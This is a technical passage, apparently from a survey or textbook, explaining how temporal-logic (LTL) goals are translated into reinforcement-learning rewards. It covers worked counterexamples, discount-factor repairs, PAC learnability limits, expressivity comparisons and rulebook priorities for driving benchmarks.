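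The Rabin automaton has one pair for g₀ and another for g₁, so each reward function covers only one of the two squares. A robot trained on the g₀ reward gains nothing by resting on g₁, so when it lands there it sets off again and risks entering the forbidden corner. With p = ½, let x be its chance of ending on g₀. Half the time it lands on g₀ at once. Otherwise it lands on g₁ and has a ½ chance of getting back to the start, so x = ½ + ½ × ½ × x, which gives x = ⅔. The g₁ reward gives the same result. Both rewards come from the formula, but the best policy under each fails a third of the time on a task the robot can always complete.

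In the other counterexample there is only one pair and its bad set is empty, so every accepting transition earns the same fixed reward. One action satisfies the formula with certainty. A second action leads to one of two squares at random, with probabilities p and 1 − p. When p is above ½, the policy with the highest average reward chooses the second action and so does not satisfy the formula with certainty. The same policy also has the highest discounted return for discount factors close to 1.

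The fault is that the reward depends on how often accepting visits happen, while the formula depends only on whether they continue forever. Hahn and colleagues illustrate the difference by comparing two policies. In a version of their comparison with numbers added, policy A has a 0.9 chance of reaching a cycle that visits an accepting state every 10 steps, and policy B has a 0.5 chance of reaching a cycle that visits one at every step. If either policy misses its cycle, it never visits an accepting state. Policy A is better by the formula because it satisfies it with probability 0.9, compared with 0.5 for policy B.

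Suppose that each accepting visit gives a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the clock starts at the first visit. Then

A = 0.9 × (1 + 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + …) = 0.9 / (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 9.4

B = 0.5 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50

Training therefore favours B by a wide margin. As in the coffee loop, the agent does better by collecting a reward frequently than by completing the task reliably, even though nobody tuned this reward by hand.

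### Two repairs

Hahn and colleagues repaired the reward by adding a sink, a state the agent can never leave, to the product. At every accepting transition, the run moves to the sink with a small probability, 1 − ζ, and otherwise continues as before. The training objective is the probability of reaching the sink. A run with k accepting transitions reaches it with probability 1 − ζᵏ. A run with infinitely many reaches it with probability 1, whether they come at every step or every ten steps. A therefore scores 0.9 and B scores 0.5, for any ζ between 0 and 1.

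The remaining weakness is a policy that passes some accepting states on its way to a dead end. With ζ = 0.99, a policy that makes 100 accepting transitions and then gets stuck scores 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63, although it never satisfies the formula. It would beat B. Hahn and colleagues prove that this problem disappears once ζ is close enough to 1. It is sufficient that

(1 − ζ) × f < δ

where f is the largest number of accepting transitions that any policy makes, on average, before its run settles in a closed set, and δ is the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policy and the next best. If f is 100 and δ is 0.1, any ζ above 0.999 will do.

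If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, every ζ works in theory, because only a policy that never gets stuck can reach the sink with certainty. In practice, the algorithm also has to tell the scores apart. Hahn and colleagues built a model in which one action leads through a chain of accepting transitions to a dead end, and the other leads through a chain without accepting transitions to an accepting closed set. After 20,000 training episodes with low values of ζ, the algorithm scored both actions as equally good and mixed them, so the formula held half the time. At ζ = 0.5, for example, 20 accepting transitions before a dead end give a score of about 0.999999, which is hard to distinguish from 1. When ζ was high enough, the algorithm picked the right action and the satisfaction probability jumped to 1.

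Hahn and colleagues tested the method on 21 small models, including both of their counterexamples. The largest model had 122 environment states. For each model, the learned probability matched the exact value from a model checker, a program that computes satisfaction probabilities from a complete model of the environment.

The sink makes rewards come very late on average, so training needs long episodes, as the same group explains in a later paper, *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020). Their remedy is equivalent to discounting with a "biased" discount.

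Bozkurt and colleagues had already taken a similar route by using two discount factors and no sink. An accepting state gives a reward of 1 − β and discounts everything after it by β. Every other state gives no reward and discounts by γ, which is much closer to 1. If γ were exactly 1, a run with k accepting visits would earn

(1 − β)(1 + β + β² + … + βᵏ⁻¹) = 1 − βᵏ

which is also its chance of reaching Hahn and colleagues' sink when ζ = β. The two repairs therefore rest on the same idea, and a γ slightly below 1 adds ordinary discounting between visits.

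For policy A, let V be the return from an accepting state on the cycle. The robot receives 1 − β, passes through nine other states, and is then back where it started, so V = (1 − β) + βγ⁹V. Solving for V gives

V = (1 − β) / (1 − βγ⁹)

With β = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999, V is about 0.92, so A is worth 0.9 × 0.92, or about 0.83. Policy B's accepting state is worth exactly 1, so B is worth 0.5 and training now favours A. With γ = 0.9, V falls to about 0.016 and training favours B again.

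| Reward | Policy A | Policy B | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per accepting visit, discount 0.99 | 9.4 | 50 | B |
| Sink state, any ζ | 0.9 | 0.5 | A |
| Two discounts, β = 0.99, γ = 0.9999 | 0.83 | 0.5 | A |
| Two discounts, β = 0.99, γ = 0.99 | 0.094 | 0.5 | B |
| Two discounts, β = 0.99, γ = 0.9 | 0.015 | 0.5 | B |
| Two discounts, β = 0.99, γ = 0.9999, but A's cycle takes 100 steps | 0.46 | 0.5 | B |

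When γ equals β, the scheme just multiplies the original reward by 0.01, which leaves the same wrong best policy. The scheme corrects the best policy because the two discount factors differ.

Bozkurt and colleagues tested the scheme on a grid where the robot slips sideways 20% of the time. The task was to reach a safe square and stay there without entering an unsafe one. The shortest route carried a 20% risk of entering an unsafe square. With β = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the robot learned over 100,000 episodes to take a different route that reached safety with probability 1. The office example involved the same choice, but there a single discount of 0.99 favoured the risky option.

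### The threshold depends on the environment

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the expected return of any policy approaches its satisfaction probability as both discounts approach 1, provided that γ does so fast enough for (1 − γ)/(1 − β) to shrink to zero. One rule that works is β = 1 − √(1 − γ), which gives the pair used above, β = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999. A finite product has only finitely many deterministic policies that depend on the current state alone, so above some threshold for γ, the best policy for the reward is also best for the formula.

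The proof establishes that a threshold exists, but designers can't calculate its value from the formula alone. For A and B with β = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.9991. If A's cycle takes 100 steps, the threshold rises to about 0.99992, so a γ of 0.9999 gives the wrong answer, as the last row of the table shows. The threshold also depends on how close the competing policies are. If the best policy satisfies the formula with probability 0.9 and the next best with probability 0.899, the returns must approximate these probabilities very closely to guarantee the right order. To calculate the threshold exactly, designers would need the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know at the start of learning.

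A wrong choice of γ may also be hard to notice afterwards. Suppose the designers train with γ = 0.9 and get policy B. Its expected return and satisfaction probability are both 0.5. Unlike in the coffee loop, training and evaluation agree, so the designers see no sign of a problem, even though another policy has a satisfaction probability of 0.9.

Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, tried to make the choice explicit. They cap the reward at an accepting state at U, which plays the part of 1 − β, and set

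U = 1/C and γ = 1 − 1/(C × N + D)

C is the expected number of accepting visits before the run settles in a closed set with no accepting state. D is the expected number of non-accepting states before it settles in an accepting closed set, and N is the expected number of steps between accepting visits after that. Upper bounds on these quantities are also enough. In one test world, the robot passes a random gate, and some accepting squares that are easy to find lead to a dead end. There, C and D are at most about 10 and N is 1, so U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95 suffice.

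They then varied the settings from a default of U = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, using a model checker to compute the exact satisfaction probability of each learned policy. With γ = 0.9, or with U = 0.5, training did not converge to the best policy. More cautious settings, γ = 0.995 or U = 0.01, did no harm. Shao and Kwiatkowska note that earlier studies had judged such settings only indirectly, by inspecting learned values or comparing the rewards that agents earned. Those checks evaluate a policy by the same objective used to train it, so they would not have revealed the problem with policy B.

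For general environments, they suggest bounding C and D by the number of states divided by the smallest non-zero transition probability. This bound looks too low for some environments. For example, suppose a robot needs ten successes in a row to reach its goal, each attempt succeeds with probability ½, and any failure sends it back to the start. There are 11 states, so the bound is 22, but the robot needs 2,046 steps on average. A designer who relied on the bound could choose a γ that is too small and believe that a theorem justified the choice.

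Designers of derived rewards therefore still have to choose numbers, just as designers of hand-written rewards do. A shaping bonus can be too large or too small, and no theorem shows which way to move it. With the two discounts, however, designers know that moving both towards 1 along a suitable path will eventually give the right best policy. Setting a discount very close to 1 slows learning, though, because wrong estimates take longer to correct.

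### Why one discount cannot suit every environment

A reward that works without knowledge of the transition probabilities would be better. Alur and colleagues define a translation as a function that takes the states, actions, labels and formula and returns a reward. It preserves optimality if, for every possible set of transition probabilities, each best policy for the reward is also a best policy for the formula. They prove that no translation to discounted rewards preserves optimality for all LTL formulas.

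An example from Jothimurugan and colleagues can be pictured as a robot trying to reach a room. The robot can take a lift, which brings it there in one step half the time and otherwise gets stuck forever, or wait by a door that opens with probability ε at each step. For the formula "eventually reach the room", waiting is best whenever ε is above 0, because the door eventually opens with probability 1.

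Now give the robot a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the room. The returns are

lift = γ / [2(1 − γ)]

door = εγ² / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)]

The lift is worth more in training when ε is less than (1 − γ)/γ. With γ = 0.99, that means ε below about 0.0101, or an average wait of more than 99 steps at the door. With γ = 0.9999, the door has to be about a hundred times slower. For any discount chosen in advance, a slow enough door makes the lift worth more.

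This reward is only one candidate, but a short argument rules out the others. Suppose that some discounted reward worked for every ε. Then the door's return would be strictly higher than the lift's whenever ε was above 0. Discounted returns change only slightly when the probabilities change slightly, so the door's return would still be at least as high as the lift's at ε = 0. But at ε = 0 the door never opens and the lift is the only way to reach the room, so the lift's return would have to be strictly higher, which is a contradiction. The argument doesn't depend on how the reward is computed, so giving the reward a memory doesn't help, and Alur and colleagues' theorem covers reward machines as well.

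This is compatible with Bozkurt and colleagues' theorem, because every environment has a discount that is good enough, even though no single discount is good enough for all environments. How much this matters depends on what the designers know. Someone who wrote the simulator knows how often the door opens and can choose γ accordingly. For a robot in a real building, the designers would have to estimate how often it opens, and the frequencies of rare events are the hardest to estimate.

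### Discounting only when a reward arrives

Discounting the wait causes the problem, so in 2023 Voloshin and colleagues proposed eventual discounting, which applies the discount only at steps with a positive reward. The first accepting visit is worth 1, the next γ and the one after that γ², however many steps lie between them. In the lift example, waiting by the door no longer reduces the return, so the door has the higher value for every ε above 0. With γ = 0.99, policy A is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 and policy B is worth 50, which is the right order regardless of the length of A's cycle.

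Papers disagree about whether eventual discounting preserves optimal behaviour. Jothimurugan and colleagues say that it does. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, say that it generally doesn't, unless the discount factor is suitable. The earlier example of a policy that makes 100 accepting visits and then gets stuck supports Le, Wagner and colleagues. With γ = 0.99, this policy earns (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)/0.01, or about 63, under eventual discounting. If the only alternative were B, which satisfies the formula half the time, training would choose the policy that never satisfies it. Apart from a constant factor, the objective is the same as the sink construction with ζ = γ, so it has the same unknown threshold, but it removes the need to know how long the agent may have to wait between accepting visits.

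There is also a technical problem with leaving any step undiscounted. Many algorithms learn by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation, which also underlies the proof about shaping. Consider a dead end where the robot stays forever and earns nothing. Its true value V is 0, and the equation reads

V = 0 + γV

If γ is below 1, the only solution is V = 0. If γ is 1, the equation becomes V = V, which every number solves. Bozkurt and colleagues warn that learning may then converge to a policy that isn't optimal. For example, if the algorithm starts with all values at 1, nothing lowers the value of the dead end, so the robot has no reason to avoid it. The algorithm may therefore learn the wrong policy even when the objective is exactly right.

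Bozkurt and colleagues keep γ slightly below 1 for this reason. The solution is then unique again, but learning converges to it slowly. With γ = 0.99999, even a full update reduces the dead end's wrong value by only 0.001%, so halving the error takes about 69,000 updates. Reducing the translation mismatch can therefore increase the learning shortfall.

### Translation to average reward

Le and colleagues use the average reward per step over an endless run as the objective, with no discounting. They cover all ω-regular properties, a class that Büchi automata can express and that includes everything in LTL. They stress that their translation doesn't depend on the transition probabilities.

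Averaging isn't enough by itself. If each accepting visit gives a reward of 1, policy A averages 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 per step and policy B averages 0.5, so B still scores higher. For some formulas, a reward that depends only on the current move can't work. Le and colleagues show this with a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. At home the car can either stay or drive to the station, and from the station it returns home. Whatever the rewards, a car that makes one trip and then stays at home forever has the same long-run average as a car that never leaves, because a single trip doesn't change an average over infinitely many steps.

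The reward therefore needs a memory, which a reward machine provides. The machine can't simply give 1 per step whenever the car has reached a part of the product in which it could satisfy the formula, because a policy could then earn the maximum reward without satisfying the formula. For example, if the task is to visit a certain room infinitely often, a robot that is next door and always free to enter would earn the maximum by staying next door forever.

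Le and colleagues solve this by having the machine specify one acceptable routine for each such part of the product, with a single action for each state. The robot earns 1 at each step while it follows the routine. If it deviates, it earns nothing from then on. A run that commits to a routine averages 1, and every other run averages 0, so A can score 0.9 and B at most 0.5. The length of A's cycle no longer matters because the robot earns the reward at every step of the routine, not only at the accepting ones.

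The proof uses two inequalities. First, a policy's average reward is never higher than its satisfaction probability. Second, for every policy, there is another whose average reward is at least as high as the first policy's satisfaction probability, because the second policy can copy the first until it reaches a routine, then follow that routine. The highest achievable average reward and satisfaction probability are therefore equal, and a policy within 0.05 of the best average reward is also within 0.05 of the best satisfaction probability. None of the discounted schemes gives such a direct guarantee without a suitable discount.

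Choosing the routines requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. For cases where the designers don't know this, Le and colleagues use a machine that records every transition the agent has made so far and works out the routines from those. If the agent deviates from a routine, it can start earning reward again by discovering a new transition. Keeping this record can make the machine enormous. In the petrol example, with two places, two actions and three automaton states, the product has 72 conceivable transitions and so 2⁷² possible sets of them to record, about 5 × 10²¹, although almost none of these sets can ever occur. If the designers do know which transitions are possible, the machine is no larger than the automaton for the formula.

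The machine also has to observe the environment's own states and actions. Needing to observe them means that designers can't build the machine once from the formula and reuse it in another building. Alur and colleagues had shown that no translation to average reward works for all of LTL if the machine reads only labels such as "office". Le and colleagues' machine reads more than labels, and their result therefore doesn't contradict this.

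To learn from average rewards, Le and colleagues run an ordinary discounted algorithm repeatedly, with stricter settings each time. In round k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, the allowed error is 1/k and the allowed chance of failure is 1/k². These chances add up to less than 2, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. For any finite environment, there is also a discount factor above which the best discounted policies have the best average reward, and the rising discount factor eventually passes it. From some round on, every returned policy is therefore optimal for the formula. Le and colleagues say this is the first such guarantee for LTL that needs no prior knowledge of the transition probabilities, though it assumes finitely many states and actions and an agent that fully observes its state.

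The procedure keeps raising the discount, which eventually passes the threshold, but it never finds the threshold's value. The discount first reaches 0.9999 in round 10,000, and that is still too low if the environment contains a slow enough door. The output doesn't show whether the discount has passed the threshold, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that no bound on the training time is possible.

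## Proofs of what cannot be learned and what cannot be stated

Le and colleagues' algorithm eventually finds the best policy for any LTL formula, but nobody can bound how long that takes. Yang, Littman and Carbin prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that every other algorithm has the same problem unless the formula concerns a fixed number of steps. Other proofs concern goals that a reward or a formula can't express.

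The learning theorem uses the standard definition of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The designers choose a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. An algorithm meets the definition if, after finitely many samples, it returns a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them and the algorithm has to work in every environment.

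Yang, Littman and Carbin prove that an LTL objective is PAC-learnable if and only if there is a fixed number H such that the first H steps of any run determine whether it satisfies the formula. "The robot is at the office now and one step from now" meets this condition with H = 2. "Eventually" and "always" do not meet it, because a later step can still change the result.

### The crash that training never sees

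Suppose a robot has two gears, one in which it crashes with probability one in a million per step and one in which it never crashes. The designers want G ¬crash ("never crash") but don't know which gear is safe. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) uses an example of this form.

After 100,000 trial steps in the risky gear, the chance of seeing no crash is 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.90. Without a crash, the data from the two gears look the same, so the algorithm can only guess which is safe. Choosing the risky gear lowers the probability of satisfying the formula from 1 to 0, because over infinite time that gear crashes with probability 1.

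More samples help, but no number is enough for every environment. Let p be the chance of a crash per step and N the number of samples. The chance of seeing no crash is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, and in that case the algorithm picks the wrong gear at least half the time in one of the two possible worlds (first gear risky or second gear risky). To keep the failure probability below δ, it therefore needs

½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, which gives N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

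With δ = 0.05, that is about 2.3 million samples for p = 10⁻⁶ and 2.3 billion for p = 10⁻⁹. The probability p can be arbitrarily small.

Yang, Littman and Carbin extend the argument to every formula whose truth can't always be decided within a fixed number of steps. Each such formula has an infinite run on which a later event could always reverse the verdict, and they build a pair of environments around that run. The theorem holds even for algorithms that can restart a simulator from any state.

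They also ran existing algorithms, including those of Sadigh, Hahn, Bozkurt and their colleagues, on small environments. As they lowered the key transition probability in one environment from 0.1 to 0.001 in five steps, the number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy nine times out of ten rose steeply. A user who doesn't know this probability can't tell how far along the learning curve the algorithm is.

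Evaluation has the same weakness. In a test of 1,000 steps, the risky gear avoids a crash with probability 0.999 and the safe gear with probability 1. A hundred tests of each gear will most likely show no crash, so the testers would report a satisfaction rate of 100% for the risky gear, although its policy has a satisfaction probability of 0. The designers wrote one formula for both training and evaluation, but the tests measure a different one, "no crash in the first 1,000 steps".

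The difference can matter even though nobody needs a robot to run forever. At one step per second, the test lasts about 17 minutes. A robot that works around the clock takes 10 million steps in 116 days, and in the risky gear it will almost certainly have crashed by then.

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) cites an observation by Daca and colleagues that a statistical guarantee about an LTL formula on a Markov chain requires some information about the chain beyond the samples. Once a policy is fixed, the robot and its environment form a Markov chain, so testing a finished policy requires extra information just as training does.

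Discounted rewards do have PAC algorithms, an apparent advantage for rewards written by hand, but the PAC guarantee may not protect against a crash. Suppose the designers give a penalty of −1 for a crash and use a discount factor of 0.99. The risky gear then has an expected return of about −0.0001, compared with 0 for the safe one. Both gears are nearly optimal for this reward, so the guarantee is easy to meet with either one.

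### Making the goal learnable

Several approaches avoid the theorem, but most of them change the goal. The simplest is to set a time limit and use a logic for finite runs, such as LTLf. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the formula and the test measure the same thing, and the risky gear does score 0.999. But statements about the long run lose their meaning. G F office now means only "at the office at the last step", and Alur and colleagues point out that F G office means the same, so a patrol and a permanent posting become the same task.

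Alternatively, designers can discount the formula itself. Alur and colleagues study a version of LTL in which each temporal operator has a discount factor λ below 1 and each run scores between 0 and 1. For "eventually office", a run scores λⁿ if the robot first reaches the office at step n, and 0 if it never does. For "always safe", a run scores 1 − λⁿ if the first failure is at step n, and 1 if there is none. The score is therefore higher when the robot reaches the office sooner or stays safe longer.

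| Version of "never crash" | Score of the risky gear | Score of the safe gear |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | 0 | 1 |
| No crash in 1,000 steps | 0.999 | 1 |
| No crash in 10 million steps | 0.00005 | 1 |
| Discounted, λ = 0.99 | 0.9999 | 1 |
| Discounted, λ = 0.9999 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Discounted, λ = 0.999999 | 0.5 | 1 |

Discounting makes the goal learnable because events in the distant future hardly affect the score. With λ = 0.99, nothing after about step 460 can change it by more than 0.01, so the PAC algorithm plans for that many steps and ignores the rest. It also stores the whole history of labels, and the number of possible histories can double with every step, so the proof shows that learning is possible in principle, not that it is practical. With λ = 0.999999, the cut-off moves to about 4.6 million steps, and learning again requires a great deal of experience.

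If every operator in the formula has the same discount factor, Alur and colleagues can build a reward machine whose discounted return equals the formula's score on every run. For "eventually office", the machine gives nothing until the robot arrives and 1 − λ at every step from then on:

(1 − λ)(λⁿ + λⁿ⁺¹ + λⁿ⁺² + …) = λⁿ

The construction replaces each reward c with (1 − λ) − c for a negated formula. It doesn't use the transition probabilities, so designers don't have to guess discount thresholds as they do for ordinary LTL. If they also evaluate with the discounted formula, there is no translation mismatch.

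The mismatch disappears because the evaluation has changed. In the slippery office, the short route scores just under 0.9 on F office ∧ G ¬decoration with λ = 0.99, and the safe detour scores 0.85, so training and evaluation now both rank the risky route higher. Designers who wanted the safe route have replaced a translation mismatch with a specification mismatch, which is harder to notice because the training and evaluation scores match.

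Discounting also creates trade-offs between parts of a goal. The score of "A and B" is the lower of the two scores. Suppose the robot already has the coffee and the only way to the office is across a decoration, with the office one step beyond it. If the robot breaks the decoration at step 5 and reaches the office at step 6, "eventually office" scores 0.94 but "never a decoration" scores 0.05, so the run scores 0.05. The best policy is to stand still, break the decoration at step 68 and deliver the coffee at step 69, which scores about 0.5 but involves a delay that nobody writing the formula would have wanted.

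If a formula uses different discount factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory. Alur and colleagues show this with a robot that spends a random amount of time in its starting state. The longer it was held there, the longer it should stay in the next state, so it has to keep a count of that time, which can grow without limit.

Designers can also keep the formula and assume more about the environment. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* sorts earlier work by what it assumes. Fu and Topcu's algorithm needs to know which transitions are possible. In the example, that knowledge would settle the choice of gear without any trials, since only one gear can lead to a crash. Brázdil and colleagues instead use the smallest non-zero transition probability, which somebody has to supply, so their guarantee depends on that number being right. If the designers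 declare that it is at least 1 in 10,000, then 30,000 steps without a crash are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that a gear is safe. But the true figure in the example is 1 in a million, so the risky gear would pass this trial 97% of the time.

The same survey lists an algorithm by Voloshin and colleagues that assumes a generative model, a simulator in which it can sample any state and action. That assumption can't be enough by itself, because the impossibility theorem applies even with such a simulator.

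Another approach keeps the formula but weakens the guarantee. An algorithm by Ashok and colleagues returns a policy together with the smallest ε it can certify within a time budget. Yang, Littman and Carbin note that this ε can be 1. The certificate is then uninformative, because satisfaction probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

### What rewards and formulas can rank

Even with unlimited experience, designers could train only for goals they can express in their notation. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 notations, including LTL, reward machines, average reward and Markov rewards (discounted rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state).

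Any objective ranks the policies in an environment from best to worst, possibly with ties. Subramani and colleagues count one notation as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking the other can. They determine whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs of notations. They compare whole rankings rather than only the best policies because training often stops short of the optimum, and what the agent learns then depends on how the objective ranks the suboptimal policies.

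One of their examples is similar to the robot with two gears. The agent starts in a safe state and at each step either stays or moves to a trap with no exit. The policy sets the probability α of moving. The formula "never enter the trap" gives a score of 1 if α is 0. For any other α, the agent eventually enters the trap, so the score is 0. LTL therefore ranks the policy with α = 0 first and ties all the others.

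No Markov reward or reward machine can produce this ranking, for the same reason as with the lift and the door. A slight change in a probability can't make a discounted return jump, so if all the careless policies tied, the careful one would have to tie with them. For example, with a reward of 1 per step in the safe state and γ = 0.99, the return falls from 100 at α = 0 to about 99.99 at α = 10⁻⁶, about 50 at α = 0.01 and 1 at α = 1.

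This is not obviously a defect of rewards. The best policy under the reward above is the right one, and the reward also ranks an agent that enters the trap once in a million steps above one that enters it immediately. Most designers would agree with that ranking, and a learning algorithm could use it to improve gradually, but the formula provides no such guidance.

A reward can rank three deterministic policies in strict order in a deterministic environment, but a single LTL formula can't. Each policy produces one run, which either satisfies the formula or doesn't, so the formula allows at most two ranks. Suppose one robot delivers coffee in 6 steps, another in 16, and a third never delivers. A reward of 1 on delivery with γ = 0.99 gives them discounted returns of 0.94, 0.85 and 0. A formula can separate the first robot from the others with a 10-step deadline, or the third from the others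 with "eventually", but no single formula can do both.

Some reasonable goals cannot be expressed in either notation. One is a fixed limit on risk, such as the 0.9999 suggested earlier for cars, with no preference among the policies that meet it. Subramani and colleagues prove that such threshold objectives cannot be expressed as the expected value of any score attached to runs. Satisfaction probabilities and reward-machine returns are both such expected values.

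The comparison covers only policies that choose actions from the current state alone. It leaves out policies with memory, such as a robot that remembers whether it has collected the coffee, which are the reason people use automata. The proofs that one notation can't match another still hold for policies with memory, but some of the proofs that one can match another fail.

There are also tasks for which no Markov reward makes exactly the right policies optimal. Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), give the example "always go in the same direction". For a robot patrolling a ring-shaped corridor, this means that clockwise and anticlockwise patrols are equally good, but turning back is worse. Under any Markov reward, a policy is optimal if and only if it always chooses one of the best actions for the current state. If both patrols are optimal, both directions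 are best actions in every state, so a robot that keeps turning around is optimal too. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study the problem more generally, using three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable behaviours, a partial ranking of behaviours, or a partial ranking of trajectories. They prove that each type includes tasks that no Markov reward captures. They also provide algorithms that construct a suitable reward for a given task or correctly report that none exists.

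According to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a simple addition to the state can resolve a counterexample of this kind. In the corridor, the state would also record the direction of the first move, and the reward would be −1 whenever the robot reverses. The automaton for (G clockwise) ∨ (G anticlockwise) keeps this record automatically, but designers could also write a reward machine by hand to do the same. Either way, the advantage over a plain reward here comes from the memory.

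Memory doesn't help with another of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which the only acceptable policy takes a particular action in a second state but never reaches that state because of its first action. Policies that differ only in the second state produce identical runs, so any objective that scores runs, including every LTL formula, must give them the same score. The robot that never spills anything is an example, because it satisfies its clean-up clause vacuously, whatever it would do after a spill.

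Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that several Markov rewards together can characterise every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. According to Subramani and colleagues, the definition counts a policy as acceptable if each of its returns is above a lower bound, so designers who use this method must choose a bound for each reward.

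### Ties in a yes-or-no objective

The two-rank limit has practical consequences both for behaviors that violate a formula and for those that satisfy it. If the only way to the office crosses a decoration, no policy can satisfy the original coffee formula, F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration. A robot that breaks one decoration and delivers the coffee scores 0, and so do a robot that stays at the machine and one that breaks every decoration in the building. The designers surely prefer some of these robots to others, but the formula doesn't express that preference. A reward that faithfully reproduces the satisfaction probability is 0 for every policy, so it gives training no signal.

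A robot that delivers in 6 steps and one that wanders for 600 steps before delivering both score 1. The amount of battery a robot uses doesn't affect its score either, as long as it arrives.

Discounting happens to break the second kind of tie. With a reward of 1 on delivery and γ = 0.99, the quick robot earns 0.94 and the slow one 0.002. Training therefore favors the quick robot, which is helpful in this case, although the evaluation scores both the same. Le and colleagues' translation to average reward removes this preference, since a finite delay doesn't change the average. In general, the more closely a reward matches the satisfaction probability, the less it separates policies that are equally likely to satisfy the specification.

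STL's robustness score is one way to break such ties. The alternatives below keep yes-or-no rules and add another criterion to choose between tied policies.

### Ranking the rules

Drivers often have to break one rule to keep another. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waymo car that swerved out of its lane when a scooter rider fell in front of it. A formula that requires both "hit nobody" and "stay in lane" would give that car the same score as one that stayed in its lane and hit the rider.

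*ScenicRules* is a benchmark for driving systems with 19 rules, arranged by priority in a rulebook. Since 19 rules have more than 10³⁵ possible orders, Chang and colleagues rank groups of rules instead. Safety-critical rules, such as avoiding collisions, come first by default, while progress and passenger comfort come last. Designers can change the order for special cases, such as letting an ambulance drive against traffic.

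The benchmark gives each rule an error weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules ranked below it, and a run's error value is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks. Each weight exceeds the sum of those below it, so breaking a higher rule is always worse than breaking all the lower ones. In the blocked office, this ranking breaks the tie between staying put and delivering the coffee promptly across the decoration. If the designers rank "break no decorations" first (weight 4), "deliver the coffee" second (weight 2) and "finish within 20 steps" third (weight 1), staying put breaks the last two rules and scores 3, while the delivery scores 4, so staying put is better. If they swap the first two rules, the delivery is better, with a score of 2 against 5.

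That holds for a single run. When error values are averaged over many runs, the weights determine how much risk of one error offsets another. In the first ranking, a 1% chance of breaking a decoration adds 0.04 to the average, while certainly missing the deadline adds 1. A learner that minimises the average would therefore risk the decoration to meet the deadline. Strict priority between probabilities would forbid this, but then a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk of breakage would outweigh any delay. Subramani and colleagues note that no single number can represent certain strict priority orderings, so an algorithm that maximises one reward can't always follow them exactly.

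Breaking ten decorations also carries the same weight as breaking one. To account for such differences, Chang and colleagues give each rule a violation score, such as the kinetic energy of a collision. Many of the rules also contain thresholds, such as a minimum distance to other vehicles and a minimum time to collision.

In 92 traffic scenarios, the rulebook agreed with people's preferences between pairs of trajectories 80.9% of the time, and tuning the thresholds raised this to 81.8%. The median annotator agreed with the group's preference only about 84% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. The comparison left out progress and comfort because of limits in the data, so it doesn't show how well the rulebook balances safety against progress, the balance that the hand-designed driving rewards got wrong.

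Small changes in how the researchers wrote a rule affected the results. By default, "stay on the correct side of the road" applies to the whole car. Applying it only to the car's centre changed the preferred trajectory in 69 pairs and lowered agreement to about 79%. Another variant used the car's heading instead of its future path to determine which vehicles counted as "in front". This changed only 23 preferences, but a different rule decided the outcome in 251 pairs. The overall agreement rate can therefore stay almost the same even when different rules decide many of the outcomes.

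The right order also depended on the situation. In one scenario, where pedestrians walked up close to the car, the default rulebook favoured swerving to keep a distance, but most people wanted the car to hold its course. Agreement rose to about 86% when Chang and colleagues adjusted the ranking separately for each scenario, although some increase was to be expected because they fitted each ranking to that scenario's own preferences.

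### Adding prices and rewards

Another way to handle an impossible goal is to look for the smallest violation. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) describes a form of this called a repair machine, which lets the agent change some of the labels before the automaton reads them. Each change carries a penalty, and the aim is to satisfy the formula with the lowest total penalty. The choice of penalties therefore determines which violation counts as smallest. In the blocked office, the robot could cross the decoration and erase the label "decoration", or stay where it is and add the label "office". It delivers the coffee if erasing carries a penalty of 1 and adding a penalty of 3, but stays where it is if the penalties are swapped.

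The same paper's main proposal, the omega-regular reward machine, also deals with ties between policies that satisfy the formula. It is a Büchi automaton that also outputs rewards. The agent should first maximise the probability of satisfying the formula and then, among the policies that do so, maximise the discounted reward. The reward can express preferences that don't belong in the formula, such as taking a more efficient path or collecting the mail before the coffee so that the coffee stays hot.

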